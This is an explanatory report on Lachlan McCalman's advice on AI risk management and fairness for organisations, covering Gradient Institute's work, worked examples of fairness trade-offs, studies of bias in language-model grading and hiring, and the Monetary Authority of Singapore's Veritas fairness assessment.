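# Lachlan McCalman's advice on AI risk management and governance for organisations

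## McCalman's work and the texts that carry his advice

Lachlan McCalman is an Australian machine learning practitioner and a co-founder of the Gradient Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Sydney that advises companies and government agencies on artificial intelligence. His advice starts from the problem that software making decisions for an organisation gives no weight to anything people left out of its instructions. A loan officer who saw a rule producing cruel or illegal results might stop and ask someone, but a program that scores loan applications would keep applying the rule.

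Gradient Institute's *Practical Challenges for Ethical AI* (2019), a white paper that McCalman wrote with seven colleagues, gives the example of a bank that wants to approve the loans that will earn it the most in the long run. Its designers train a model on data about whether past customers repaid, the model estimates each new applicant's probability of repaying, and the system approves loans to maximise profit. In a simplified version, suppose a repaid loan earns the bank $1,000 and a default costs it $9,000. Lending to someone who repays with probability *p* is then profitable on average when 1,000*p* is greater than 9,000(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 0.9. Nothing else about the applicant enters the decision. If the bank could maximise profit by refusing every member of some racial minority, the system would refuse them all, and nothing in it would flag this as discrimination.

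In this report, an *AI system* is software that produces predictions, decisions, content or actions from data, together with the process people use it in, so the bank's system includes the staff who handle appeals as well as the model. Its *objective* is the quantity that its builders make it maximise or minimise (in the bank's case, profit). The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system, even if it bought the model from a vendor. An *accountable owner* is the named person who answers for a system's purpose, effects and continued use. *Monitoring* means regularly measuring a system while it is in use, against limits that people set beforehand.

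McCalman (2018) wrote in *Ethics by numbers* that machine learning algorithms "work blindly towards the mathematical objective set by their designers", and most of his advice follows from this. People have to state what the system is for, including the parts they would normally leave to common sense. Someone has to be accountable for the system, and someone has to measure whom it affects and keep measuring after launch.

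### From error bars to ethics

McCalman came to the subject from physics and statistics. He has honours in theoretical physics and a PhD in machine learning, according to his author profile, The Conversation's *Lachlan McCalman*, and he specialised in problems with little data, where a decision needs a sound estimate of how wrong a prediction might be. The usual tool for this is probabilistic machine learning, in which a model returns a range of possible answers with a probability for each, instead of a single best guess. The bibliography page *Lachlan McCalman* lists early papers on teams of robots that work out their positions together and on exploring for underground resources. At National ICT Australia (NICTA), a research centre, he led large projects with natural scientists, including a $6.6 million geothermal project for the federal government, according to his profile at the privacy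 professionals' association, IAPP's *Lachlan McCalman*.

He then led a group at Data61, the digital arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. Some of the group's work was on targeted auditing for government, in which a model estimates how likely an audit of each person or business is to find something wrong, and a government agency audits those at the top of the list. A false alarm in a geothermal survey leads to a wasted drill hole, but in this work it puts an innocent person through an audit. If the model makes more false alarms about one group of people, that group gets more of the audits. IAPP traces his and his team's concern with ethics to their work at Data61.

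McCalman's training shows in his advice, which treats unfairness as something measurable that an engineer can write into an objective and then check. But he did not think engineers could settle everything. In an undated interview for *D61+ Live*, an annual showcase by CSIRO's Data61, he described two difficulties. The first is deciding which notion of fairness applies to a given system, whose disadvantage counts, and how much profit or efficiency to give up for fairness. He called these ethical questions and said they must be answered in considerable detail before anyone can encode the answers. The second is the technical job of building a system that delivers those answers. He said that even getting the answers from people is hard, because they are bad at writing down trade-offs as numbers.

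He also raised a difficulty that engineering cannot remove. Companies and governments have to meet profit targets, savings targets and performance indicators, so it is hard to ask them to give any of that up for fairness. His only remedy was to ask anyway, on the ground that the alternative is disaster. This is a real weakness in the advice, which guides willing organisations but gives others little reason to start. He deserves some credit for stating it himself.

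McCalman had moved to the Gradient Institute by March 2019. The institute's dated list of posts, *Articles*, gives his title as Chief Practitioner in that month and still in April 2022. Its people page, *Our Team*, now lists him as "Co-founder and former CTO", alongside outside fellows from universities and industry. His current role and the date he stopped being CTO are unknown, because the page gives neither and profiles elsewhere are out of date. IAPP still lists him as Chief Practitioner, and The Conversation still lists him at Data61. If he became CTO after being Chief Practitioner, he did so after April 2022.

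### Who wrote what

Much of the guidance that circulates under the Gradient name is not McCalman's, or is his only in part. Besides the Data61 interview, four pieces are his alone:

- *Ethics by numbers*, August 2018, on what a simple objective leaves out. It first ran in The Conversation. The article on the World Economic Forum's *Lachlan McCalman* page, "How can we build machines that feel empathy?", opens with the same two sentences and appears to be the same text under a new title.
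- *Whose ethics?*, March 2019, a blog post on who decides the values that go into a system. The notice Gradient Institute's *Whose ethics?* confirms him as its author.
- A post of April 2021 on assessing fairness in finance, about work with the Monetary Authority of Singapore.
- Gradient Institute's *Caution*, April 2022, on the risks of immersive virtual worlds. The institute's own copy has no byline, but its list of posts credits him.

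The co-authored work is longer and more technical. The 2019 white paper lists its eight authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who wrote which part. Its central premise, that a system accounts only for the objectives and constraints people give it, already appears in the article McCalman signed sixteen months earlier, so it is safe to attribute to him. The 2018 article has nothing like the white paper's chapter on regulation, and credit for that chapter should go to the group. His bibliography then lists two research papers. The first, from 2020, covers fairness in systems that output a number, such as a price, whereas most earlier methods dealt with yes-or-no decisions. The second, *Assessing AI Fairness in Finance*, appeared in the magazine *Computer* in 2022.

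*The metaverse and the NSW Government* (Lu, McCalman and colleagues, 2022) is the most extensive advice to a single government that bears McCalman's name. It makes sixteen recommendations to the state of New South Wales about persistent virtual worlds that people enter through headsets. Several are specific to headsets and avatars. The governance recommendations are more general, because they propose that the state copy the arrangements it already had for AI. The four authors suggested this because both technologies have blurry boundaries, require expertise that a government may lack, and are often bought from outside suppliers.

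Lu and colleagues advised the state to write down its main design trade-offs, such as those between the interests of a developer, a resident and the regulator, and to train senior staff in their own responsibilities as well as in the technology. For a first pilot, they wanted a project that added to an existing service rather than replacing it, and whose unintended consequences staff could predict and control. They held the government fully accountable for whatever it offers the public, even where a third party supplied some of the parts, so they proposed that the state could require suppliers to disclose how a product works, how they tested it, what data it collects and what harm it might do. The metaverse has since largely dropped out of policy discussion, but the same disclosure requirement would work equally well for a department buying a chatbot.

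That report is dated 28 October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it is the latest text found with McCalman's name on it. His examples are systems that predict a grade, a repayment or a risk, and the word "blindly" is accurate for those. A large language model is trained on a great deal of human writing and often raises considerations that nobody put in its instructions, so the premise needs restating before it applies to such models. The institute has since worked on them without him, as far as the record shows. It produced *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), on what can go wrong when several AI agents built on language models work together inside one organisation, and a follow-up, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026). Neither lists McCalman among the people thanked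 for detailed feedback, and neither is evidence of his views. The national guidance for businesses that the institute helped the Australian government write in 2025 should not be taken as evidence of his views either.

### The institute behind the advice

The insurer IAG, Data61 and the University of Sydney announced the Gradient Institute in December 2018. Open Forum's *New Australian institute to explore ethical Artificial Intelligence* named Bill Simpson-Young as chief executive and Tiberio Caetano as chief scientist, and did not mention McCalman. The institute planned to do research, run practical projects with organisations, advocate on policy, raise public awareness and provide training. A later merger with a consultancy, described in Gradient Institute's *Welcome to the Ethical AI Advisory team*, strengthened its work with organisations and let it offer services to everyone from data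 scientists to company directors.

Organisations can book a one-hour call with a researcher, commission a fixed-scope project or keep the institute on a retainer, according to Gradient Institute's *Advisory & Guidance*. The institute also assesses clients' AI systems and governance arrangements against established standards. Gradient Institute's *Training* describes separate courses for different audiences. Developers and product owners get a full day on defining and measuring objectives, sources of unintended harm, fairness, accountability and monitoring. This syllabus is very close to McCalman's advice, though the institute does not say who designed it. Executives get three hours on governance, and boards can take a one-hour version. An hour is not much for the people who carry the final responsibility, given the 2019 white paper's warning that senior decision-makers may lack the background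 to understand these systems.

Gradient Institute's policy work consists of making submissions and serving on advisory bodies. Its *2025 Impact Report* lists four formal submissions since July 2023, to the Treasury, the industry department and the Productivity Commission, that argued for an Australian AI safety institute. The government announced one in November 2025, with $30 million in funding over four years. Gradient acknowledges that many others had also pressed for it. According to Gradient's home page, *Science-based clarity in an uncertain AI landscape*, the new body then commissioned its first publication from Gradient.

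The institute describes itself as independent in *Safe and Responsible AI for Public Benefit*: "We answer only to our mission, not to commercial or political interests." It is a registered charity with no shareholders, and it sells no AI products. But it has several ties to the insurer IAG, which was the lead partner at its founding and is a foundation member along with the University of Sydney. Caetano came from Ambiata, a machine learning company he had co-founded and IAG had bought. Julie Batch, then IAG's chief customer officer, said at the time that IAG hoped to be an early adopter of the institute's tools, and she now sits on the institute's board. An analytics director at IAG is one of the institute's fellows. IAG is also a partner in a research grant on how to make insurance socially responsible in the age of AI.

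Insurers use predictive models for pricing and other purposes, so IAG has a direct stake in what counts as responsible use. It would gain from advice that a deployer can satisfy with its own committees and records, and would lose from advice that called for outside approval or banned a profitable practice. The university has a weaker stake, mostly in research and reputation, though it also houses the institute. The institute's other funders and clients may also have a stake in its advice. Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, has paid for the institute's work with charities and its public education programme, and the client list on the institute's home page includes banks and the telecommunications company Telstra.

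Some evidence points the other way. In 2020 Caetano and three of the institute's fellows, including the analytics director now at IAG, argued that an insurer can have good reason to reject a pricing factor even when it is lawful and helps predict risk, according to the institute's list of posts. An insurer that acted on this argument would price less accurately. One paper cannot settle the matter, and the impact report does not break down income by funder, so an outsider cannot tell from it how much the institute would lose if IAG withdrew. It is fair to call the institute independent of any single owner, but the published facts do not establish that it is free of commercial interests. Readers have most reason to scrutinise the advice where it touches insurance or leaves a deployer to check itself.

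For 2025 the institute counted 45 education sessions, more than 4,500 people reached through talks, workshops and courses, and more than 40 organisations it worked with directly. It also says on the cover of its impact report that it helped "hundreds of organisations" build their capabilities. The total comes close to that only if it includes the 140 or so charities whose staff attended a series of eight webinars, at an average of two or three people per charity. All these figures measure activity. To show reduced harm, the institute would need something like error rates or complaints at the organisations it trained, before and after, compared with those at similar organisations it did not train. It published nothing of that sort for 2025. The report does not name McCalman, so the figures don't measure his own influence either.

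## Stating what an AI system is for and who decides

McCalman's 2018 article *Ethics by numbers* works through the case of a university that wants to stop selecting students on their previous marks and instead enrol the applicants it predicts will do well. The university trains a model on records of past applicants and the marks they went on to earn. Training adjusts the model's many parameters until its predictions meet a mathematical objective as closely as possible. The most common objective is a small average error over all the records, which McCalman wrote does not account for unequal errors, uncertainty, historical bias or conflicting priorities.

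### Four gaps in a common objective

An average counts every record equally, so a small group has little effect on it. In McCalman's example, most students on a course are men, and the model is 90% accurate overall but only 50% accurate for women. For a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a student will pass, 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss.

He did not say how many of the applicants are women, but his figures imply that they are at most a fifth. If women are a share *w* of applicants, accuracy for men is (0.9 − 0.5*w*)/(1 − *w*), which exceeds 100% when *w* is above 0.2. If women are a tenth of applicants, accuracy for men is about 94.4%. Out of 1,000 applicants, the model then gets 50 of the 100 women and 50 of the 900 men wrong. A dean who saw only the 90% overall accuracy could not tell that half the mistakes affected a tenth of the applicants.

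McCalman's remedy was to give accuracy for men and accuracy for women equal weight in the objective. The same model scores much worse on this objective, at about 72.2%, the plain average of the two figures, so training on it would favour models that do better on women. But improving predictions for one group usually worsens them for another, which McCalman called the most difficult part of the problem. The table compares his model (A) with two invented alternatives for the same 1,000 applicants.

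| Model | Men wrong (of 900) | Women wrong (of 100) | Overall accuracy | Average of the two groups | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 90% | 72.2% | 44.4 points |
| B | 90 | 20 | 89% | 85% | 10 points |
| C | 144 | 16 | 84% | 84% | 0 points |

A has the best overall accuracy, B the best average of the two groups, and C the smallest gap. Choosing B over A means 30 fewer wrong predictions about women and 40 more about men. Whether B is better depends on *k*, the weight given to a mistake about a woman relative to a mistake about a man. The weighted total of mistakes is 50 + 50*k* for A and 90 + 20*k* for B, so B is better whenever *k* is above 4/3. Overall accuracy uses a *k* of 1, which favours A. Counting the two groups equally uses a *k* of 9, because there are nine times as many men, and this favours B. Data can't show which value is right. C makes 54 more mistakes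 about men than B and four fewer about women, so it makes sense mainly to someone who values equal accuracy for its own sake.

Risk assessments can go wrong in the same way. In 2019 the Australian government consulted on a draft ethics framework that rated an AI system's risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its cost. Caetano and Simpson-Young (2019), in *Gradient Institute’s submission to the public consultation*, objected that a risk rated this way can be low for a whole population but very high for a small part of it. They wrote on behalf of the institute's team and did not name McCalman.

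A single best guess also hides how uncertain a prediction is. Suppose the university's cut-off is 65 and the model predicts a mark of 62 for two applicants, with a likely range of 60 to 64 for one and 45 to 79 for the other. McCalman suggested that the university might give applicants with uncertain predictions the benefit of the doubt, which works only if the ranges are accurate.

Gradient Institute's 2019 white paper, which McCalman co-wrote, describes a real failure of this kind. Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that automatically recovered welfare overpayments. Welfare payments depended on fortnightly earnings, but where recipients had not supplied fortnightly figures, the system spread their annual earnings evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits would seem to have earned $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits.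 Officials appear not to have estimated how wrong this could be, and they sent many notices that greatly overstated what people owed.

Historical bias is harder to find. If professors used to mark some minority down, the model will predict low marks for its members, and its measured accuracy won't suffer, because the university checks the predictions against the same biased marks. McCalman wanted the objective to compensate for the bias, which requires the university to know how large the bias is. He and his co-authors conceded a year later that discrimination in past data can be impossible to detect without some other source. The university could, for example, have examiners re-mark a sample of old papers without names. McCalman did not mention that the university also has marks only for the applicants it enrolled, so it can't tell from its records how the people it rejected would have done.

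The white paper uses a system that screens job applications to explain why deleting gender from the data often fails as a fix. Other details correlate with gender, and without it the model may be unable to distinguish a woman who left work to raise children from a man who was unemployed. The university would also lose its only means of calculating the 50%.

### Proxies and lost judgement

The university wants students who learn well, and marks are only a measurable stand-in for that, which engineers call a *proxy*. The best-known case in Gradient Institute's white paper is an American healthcare programme that gave extra care to high-risk patients. Its algorithm estimated each patient's risk from the predicted cost of their future treatment. Researchers found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost, probably because Black patients had poorer access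 to care and so less was spent on treating them.

Suppose the programme admits anyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, and two equally ill patients have predicted costs of $10,000 and $6,000. Only the patient with the larger bills gets in, even though both predictions may be correct, so testing the algorithm's accuracy at predicting costs would not reveal the problem. The programme would need direct measures of health instead, but collecting them could intrude on patients' privacy.

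Written rules can be a poor proxy too. McCalman and his co-authors imagined a pensioner who rings a call centre to ask for more time to pay a bill after the sudden death of a partner and an expensive funeral. The rules don't allow an extension, but a human operator may grant one anyway. A simple automated system would apply the rules and refuse, so by automating its official policy the company would lose the one its staff actually followed. Before a deployer automates its staff's work, it should find out how often they bend the rules, and why.

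Past data can also reflect staff judgement without anyone noticing. One hospital model in the white paper rated pneumonia patients with asthma as having a low risk of death. Few of them died because doctors knew they were in danger and often sent them straight to intensive care. If the hospital had relied on the model's ratings instead of the doctors' judgement, it might have withdrawn the care that kept those patients alive. The designers caught the problem because they could inspect how the model reached its predictions.

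In the white paper, McCalman and his colleagues also wrote that AI may be the wrong tool if designers can't encode a reasonable ethical intent before a system starts making consequential decisions. This is good advice but hard to apply, because they also held that any encoding is likely to be an approximation, and they gave no test for when an approximation is too poor. Refusing to use AI also leaves the existing process in place, and they noted that human decision-makers get tired and take shortcuts. A deployer needs to compare the proposed system with what its staff do now, including their mistakes.

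### The ethics engineer and the people in charge

As a first step, McCalman proposed that an organisation appoint an "ethics engineer". This person would find out from the system's designers what ethical requirements the system must meet, turn them into a mathematical objective, and monitor whether the system meets it in production. He complained that this work usually fell to data scientists, if anyone did it at all.

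Much of this work is technical. At the university, someone has to count the errors by gender, build models B and C, and keep counting after launch. But choosing *k* decides which applicants lose out, and an engineer has no authority to make that choice for a university. McCalman called the balance a matter of judgement but didn't say in the article whose judgement it should be. The system's designers, whom he wanted the engineer to consult, may have no more authority than the engineer. Monitoring can also miss problems, because engineers who check a system against an objective they wrote themselves will notice if it misses the objective but may not notice that the objective was wrong. In the healthcare programme, they could have found that the cost predictions were excellent without noticing that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

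McCalman addressed that question in the post *Whose ethics?* because, according to Gradient Institute, people often asked whose ethics it would encode into the systems it worked on. He and his co-authors later cited the post in the white paper. They argued there that designers must consider the viewpoints and experiences of people a system may affect, but this requirement does not settle who makes the final decision.

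Gradient Institute's white paper calls for a person, company or public body to be ultimately accountable for any automated decision, so that people who are harmed can seek redress and the organisation has a reason to prevent harm. McCalman and his colleagues reject passing accountability down the organisation until it reaches someone who understands the model. They compare this to letting the worker who rivets an aircraft's skin choose its safety margin.

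Caetano and Simpson-Young had proposed a division of labour earlier that year. Senior decision-makers, designers, lawyers and specialists in the field list everything that matters, including possible unintended consequences. The technical team finds ways to measure those things, builds a system with adjustable settings and estimates what each setting would do. The people responsible for the system then see the trade-offs and decide whether, when and how to use it, subject to testing. An ethics engineer would fit well in the technical stage, with people in authority involved before and after. The people the system affects have a weaker place in the process, since they are included only implicitly, among "other relevant stakeholders".

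In March 2022 Gradient Institute and the Minderoo Foundation released software to help decision-makers weigh trade-offs between an AI system's objectives. The institute described it as a way for people to balance and constrain those objectives without being machine learning experts. In *AI Impact Control Panel*, the page that introduces the tool, the institute explains that no balance of objectives is objectively correct and that the choice depends on the decision-makers' values. The page credits no individual authors, so it is evidence of the institute's thinking but not specifically of McCalman's.

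The technical team first supplies the candidates, which are versions of the system the organisation could launch, along with each one's results on the chosen measures. A candidate can be a different model, a different setting or a process run by people. The decision-makers rule out any they find unacceptable. They then answer a series of questions in the software about acceptable ranges, the importance of each objective and which outcomes they prefer. The software adapts later questions to earlier answers until it identifies the candidate they like best.

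At the university, an admissions committee might insist on at least 70% accuracy for each sex, which rules out A. If the committee instead compared A with B directly and preferred B based on the numbers of mistakes, it would be treating a mistake about a woman as at least a third worse than a mistake about a man, without anyone having to write down *k*. This partly addresses the difficulty McCalman had described at Data61, that people are bad at putting trade-offs into numbers. The software also keeps a record of the questions and answers, which helps when the people who chose the settings have left.

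The committee still depends on the technical team. Gradient Institute, which labelled the panel's code as early-stage, states in the documentation that the software does not build models, choose objectives or measure performance. If the university's engineers never measured accuracy by gender, the committee would see scores of 90%, 89% and 84% and probably choose A. A committee should therefore ask which groups the engineers measured separately before it looks at any candidates.

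### Instructions in words

McCalman claimed in 2018 that people must supply a machine learning system's ethics "as an explicit mathematical formula". Caetano and Simpson-Young agreed that a computer doesn't understand an instruction such as "be fair". They thought a company would have to specify something like maximising profit while keeping profit margins on men and women no more than 10% apart. Today's large language models take instructions in ordinary words, so McCalman's claim no longer describes how people instruct a system.

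Developers also use prose to shape a model's values. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes at length the character the company wants its Claude models to have, and generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the document directly in training, including to rank the model's responses. Training still involves numerical objectives, but the deployer doesn't write them.

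A language model in the call centre could recognise that the pensioner's case was exceptional. The company would still have to decide whether the model may grant extensions, for how long, and whether it must check the caller's story. If the company leaves these questions open, the answers will depend partly on values the model's developer chose. The ethics in a deployed system may therefore be a supplier's, which is now another possible answer to the question in McCalman's title.

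Clear instructions can also fail. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, ran a test close to McCalman's university example. They wrote good answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each answer in three ways: with grammatical errors, in informal English, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, marked every version out of 10, with explicit instructions to ignore writing style. Informal English lowered essay marks by 1.9 points with Llama and 1.2 with Qwen, and non-native phrasing lowered them by 1.35 and 0.9. In mathematics and programming, no change of style reduced marks by more than 0.4 points on average. Each essay figure is based on only 20 essays. Rewriting an essay in informal English may also weaken its argument, so the lower marks may have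 been partly justified, though this explanation is less convincing for non-native phrasing.

Hiring tests support the same conclusion. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that written warnings against bias worked in simple tests but failed when the tests included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates then reached 12%, in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men, and the models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models preferred women when assessing Japanese CVs, and that an explicit fairness instruction did not remove this preference.

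Karvonen and Marks had more success with a mathematical method. They found the directions in a model's internal calculations that correlate with race and gender, and moved each candidate's value along them to a neutral midpoint. This brought the differences below 2.5% in every case. The result gives some support to McCalman's preference for formulas, but the method requires access to the model's internals, which deployers of commercial models usually don't have.

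A developer's attempts to train human values into a model can change who gets a job. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on hiring for 177 occupations. Models with this training chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. The effects were much smaller in models without the training, though those models barely responded to qualifications either. In earlier experiments, human employers gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses. An employer that switched to a model with this training might therefore treat disabled applicants better than before, but still unfairly.

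Newer models may do better than the ones in these studies, but a deployer can find out only by testing its own system on its own task. This part of McCalman's advice still applies, because someone must choose what to measure and how large a difference to accept. A university that wanted a language model to mark students' work could give it the same answers written in several styles and set a limit on the difference in marks. On the results from Jadhav and colleagues, a limit of half a point would let both models mark mathematics and programming but not essays, while a limit of two points would let them mark essays too.

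## The fairness assessment built for Singapore's financial sector

Banks, too, must choose what to measure and how large a difference between groups to accept. Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), raised this problem with the industry in 2019. According to Gradient Institute's *Designing a practical approach to AI fairness* (2022), MAS wanted to know what a bank should do if society demands that its use of AI be "fair". The resulting procedure is the most detailed one for organisations that McCalman is known to have helped write.

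### The principles and the consortium

MAS had published principles for AI in finance in 2018, fourteen of them by the count in Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. They are known as the *FEAT principles*, after fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. Li (2021), in *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas*, gave examples from an MAS official's point of view. A firm should hold an automated decision to the same ethical standards as a human one, answer for it to its board and to the people whose data it used, and tell those people that it uses AI. McCalman (2021), in *Assessing AI fairness in finance*, set out the four principles that deal with fairness:

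- Automated decisions do not systematically disadvantage any person or group, unless the firm can justify this.
- The firm can justify the personal attributes it uses as inputs to those decisions.
- The firm regularly reviews its data and models for accuracy, relevance and unintentional bias.
- The firm regularly reviews the decisions themselves, to check that the models behave as intended.

These look simple, but McCalman pointed out that they leave the hardest questions open, such as when a group counts as systematically disadvantaged. They also don't specify which *fairness measure* a bank should use. A fairness measure is a number that compares how a system treats or errs on different groups, such as the difference between its error rates for men and women. Researchers have proposed many, each expressing a different idea of fairness.

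MAS formed the Veritas consortium to put the principles into practice. The consortium had 25 members by 2020 (Finextra, *Monetary Authority of Singapore begins collation of fairness metrics for bank AI*) and more soon after. A core team developed the fairness assessment during 2020. Its members were Gradient Institute, the AI firm Element AI, the consultancy EY, the banks HSBC and UOB, and IAG's Firemark Labs Singapore. In January 2021 the consortium released two white papers and open-source code (Corneille, 2021, *MAS announces successful conclusion of the first phase of Veritas initiative*). One white paper contains the method and the other the case studies.

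McCalman's post about the work first appeared on 1 February 2021. *Assessing AI Fairness in Finance* (McCalman, Steinberg and colleagues, 2022), a four-page magazine article by six authors, then set out the ideas behind the method. The whole core team deserves credit for the method, but McCalman gave the reasons for its design under his own name.

### Three pillars

According to the article, the method rests on three pillars. The first requires a bank to "stake a claim" about what fairness means for each of its systems, then provide evidence that the system meets that definition. McCalman defended this with an example from hiring. Some people think a fair employer uses gender quotas to counter discrimination, while others think it hides applicants' gender from whoever makes the hiring decision. Both sides have reasonable arguments, and the two policies lead to different people getting jobs.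 He concluded that no industry-wide method could pick the right measure of fairness for every system, so the people responsible for each system have to pick it, preferably during design.

Under the second pillar, the bank starts by working out whom the system affects and how each of them might gain or lose, rather than by choosing from a list of fairness measures. It then builds its measures by estimating how those gains and losses fall on different groups. McCalman warned that most standard measures count every harm as equally bad. A cancelled credit card is a nuisance to a wealthy customer but can be devastating to someone who is short of money that month. He described weighing different harms and benefits against each other as an unsolved problem.

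The third pillar matches the depth of the assessment to the risk, because a large bank may run hundreds of models and cannot examine them all closely. McCalman suggested grading models by how complex they are, how autonomously they operate, how much damage their mistakes cause and how many people they affect. The riskiest systems would get the full assessment. Others would get a less detailed analysis or fewer questions, and models that only inform future research might be exempt. Banks already grade models by financial risk, so they could extend that process to cover harm to customers.

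Caetano and Simpson-Young's 2019 objection to averaged risk also applies to grading systems by the number of people they affect. A system that ruins 200 people could get a lighter assessment than one that mildly inconveniences two million. A bank can avoid this by fully assessing any system that could do severe harm, however few people it affects. It also needs to regrade a research model as soon as someone starts using its scores on customers.

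### The five parts of the assessment

The people who design, build and run a system answer 18 questions about it, and an independent assessor then judges how well the system aligns with the four fairness principles. *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics* (Jamieson and Lai, 2021) describes the assessment's five parts, labelled A to E.

In Part A, which covers the system's objectives and context, the bank describes the system's commercial purpose, whom it could help or harm, and what the bank would count as fair. The rest of the assessment depends on this part, so a group the bank leaves out here will probably be missing from the later parts too. The bank could also choose a fairness objective it already knows the system meets.

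Part B examines the data and models for unintended bias. The bank needs to know where its records came from and who is missing from them. Like the university with its rejected applicants, a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a model that looks accurate on past borrowers may be wrong about everyone else.

In Part C, the bank measures disadvantage. It chooses its fairness measures, records its reasons, and reports the results and any conflict with its commercial objectives. The main danger is choosing a measure that is easy to calculate but misses the harm that matters, such as counting refused applications when the customers who suffer most are those who got loans they couldn't afford.

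Part D covers the use of personal attributes such as nationality. Leaving an attribute out is not automatically fair, so the bank has to justify its choice, and it can support its case by comparing results with and without the attribute. But "justified" is a loose standard, because a bank could cite higher profit, and it is unclear from the principle alone whether that is enough.

In Part E, the bank explains how it will monitor the system and review its decisions. The plan is of little use unless it sets limits and names someone who can change or stop the system when it crosses one.

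Li's slides also show how a team would carry out the assessment. The team uses Part A to set the scope and adapts the other questions to the system. It then gathers the information, chooses measures, completes the analysis and writes a self-assessment report. People elsewhere in the bank give feedback on the report before the bank reports anything externally. Jamieson and Lai passed on a suggestion that firms use their existing arrangements as a basis for deciding who is accountable for the result. In Singapore this could mean making senior managers responsible for the daily operation of AI under MAS's guidelines on individual accountability, which were due to take effect in September 2021. A manager with that responsibility would be the obvious person to sign the assessment.

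### An invented loan example

In an invented example, 800 of a bank's applicants would repay a loan, 640 in group A and 160 in group B. The bank approves 576 of those in group A (90%) and 112 of those in group B (70%). It could raise group B's rate to 90% by accepting lower credit scores from that group. This would add 32 loans that borrowers repay and 12 that they don't. If the bank gains 1 unit from a good loan and loses 5 from a default, the change costs it 60 − 32 = 28 units. It could instead raise the rate to 80%, which would add 16 good loans and 4 defaults.

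| Option | Good applicants approved, A | Good applicants approved, B | Gap | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 0 |
| Halfway | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 4 |
| Equal rates | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 28 |

Closing the first half of the gap costs 4 units and closing the second half costs 24, because the bank accepts the safest of the refused applicants first. A bank that rejected equal rates as too expensive would therefore still have to explain why it did not close half the gap. The total of 28 units is only about 4% of the 688 the bank now earns from good loans, before subtracting its losses on defaults, so an assessor could reasonably question whether equal rates are too expensive.

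Under equal rates, 32 more customers in group B get a loan they can repay, while 12 end up with a debt they can't. Whether the group is better off depends on how much a default harms a borrower compared with how much a good loan helps. If the harm is less than twice the benefit, group B does best under equal rates. Between two and four times, it does best under the halfway option, and above four times, it does best with no change. The 20-point gap can't be used to work this out, because it covers only the people who would repay.

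The bank could also remove the gap by cutting group A's rate to 70%. This would turn away another 128 people who would have repaid and help nobody in group B, so a claim that covered only equal rates would be badly written. Lowering the required score for group B alone would use group membership to decide who gets a loan. The bank would have to justify this in Part D, and the law may forbid it for some attributes.

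The method requires the bank to record the gap, its choice and its reasons, but leaves the choice to the bank. McCalman would probably have regarded that as unavoidable, and it is still better than the bank never calculating the 70%.

### When the decision is an amount

Banks and insurers also set credit limits, interest rates and premiums, which have no approval rate to compare. Comparing averages isn't enough. If everyone in group A gets a limit of $5,000, while half of group B gets $1,000 and the other half $9,000, the averages are equal but the treatment is different.

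McCalman co-wrote *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information* (2020) on this problem. Regression is the prediction of a number, and mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a score *S* and a group *A*, it is

*I*(*S*; *A*) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *S*),

where *H*(*A*) is the uncertainty about a person's group and *H*(*A* | *S*) is the uncertainty that remains once someone knows the score. If the result is zero, the score reveals nothing about the group. In the credit-limit example the limit gives the group away completely, so the mutual information is as high as it can be.

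A stricter comparison includes only people with the same true outcome, such as the applicants in the loan example who would repay. Among those 800 applicants, the bank's decision provides about 0.033 bits of information about an applicant's group, out of a possible 0.72. If approval rates were equal across groups, this would be zero.

Mutual information is slow to calculate for continuous amounts, which matters because training a model may require recalculating its fairness many times. The paper contributes a set of faster approximations. McCalman and his co-authors tested them on simulated data with two groups and normally distributed outcomes and scores, where a slower method could calculate the true value very precisely. Over 100 scenarios, their approximations were about as accurate as other methods and took much less time. Their models also balanced accuracy and fairness about as well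 as a leading method did.

Few managers at a bank could say whether 0.033 bits is a lot, and the measure does not show which group is worse off. A bank could use it to find a difference and then describe that difference to managers in dollars.

### The case studies

The consortium tried its method on credit scoring and customer marketing systems. Treasury Today reported that UOB and Element AI worked on credit scoring for unsecured loans, which have no collateral. HSBC (2021) announced that it had led the marketing case, working with Gradient Institute and Firemark Labs.

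The marketing team assessed a synthetic system for choosing whom to offer a personal loan. The team started from the principle that if marketing causes someone to take a product they would not otherwise have taken, the marketing system is partly responsible for what follows. McCalman compared this to a system that persuades people to smoke. One of the team's measures was therefore how much the marketing raised the default rate above that of "walk-in" customers, who had come to the bank by themselves. The team calculated this for all customers and separately for groups at particular risk.

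This is a much better measure than the number of people who respond to an offer, but the comparison is imperfect because people who ask for a loan unprompted may differ from those who wait for an offer, in income or in how badly they need money. Their default rates would then differ even if the marketing had no effect. A bank could measure the marketing's effect more accurately by withholding the offer from a random selection of eligible customers.

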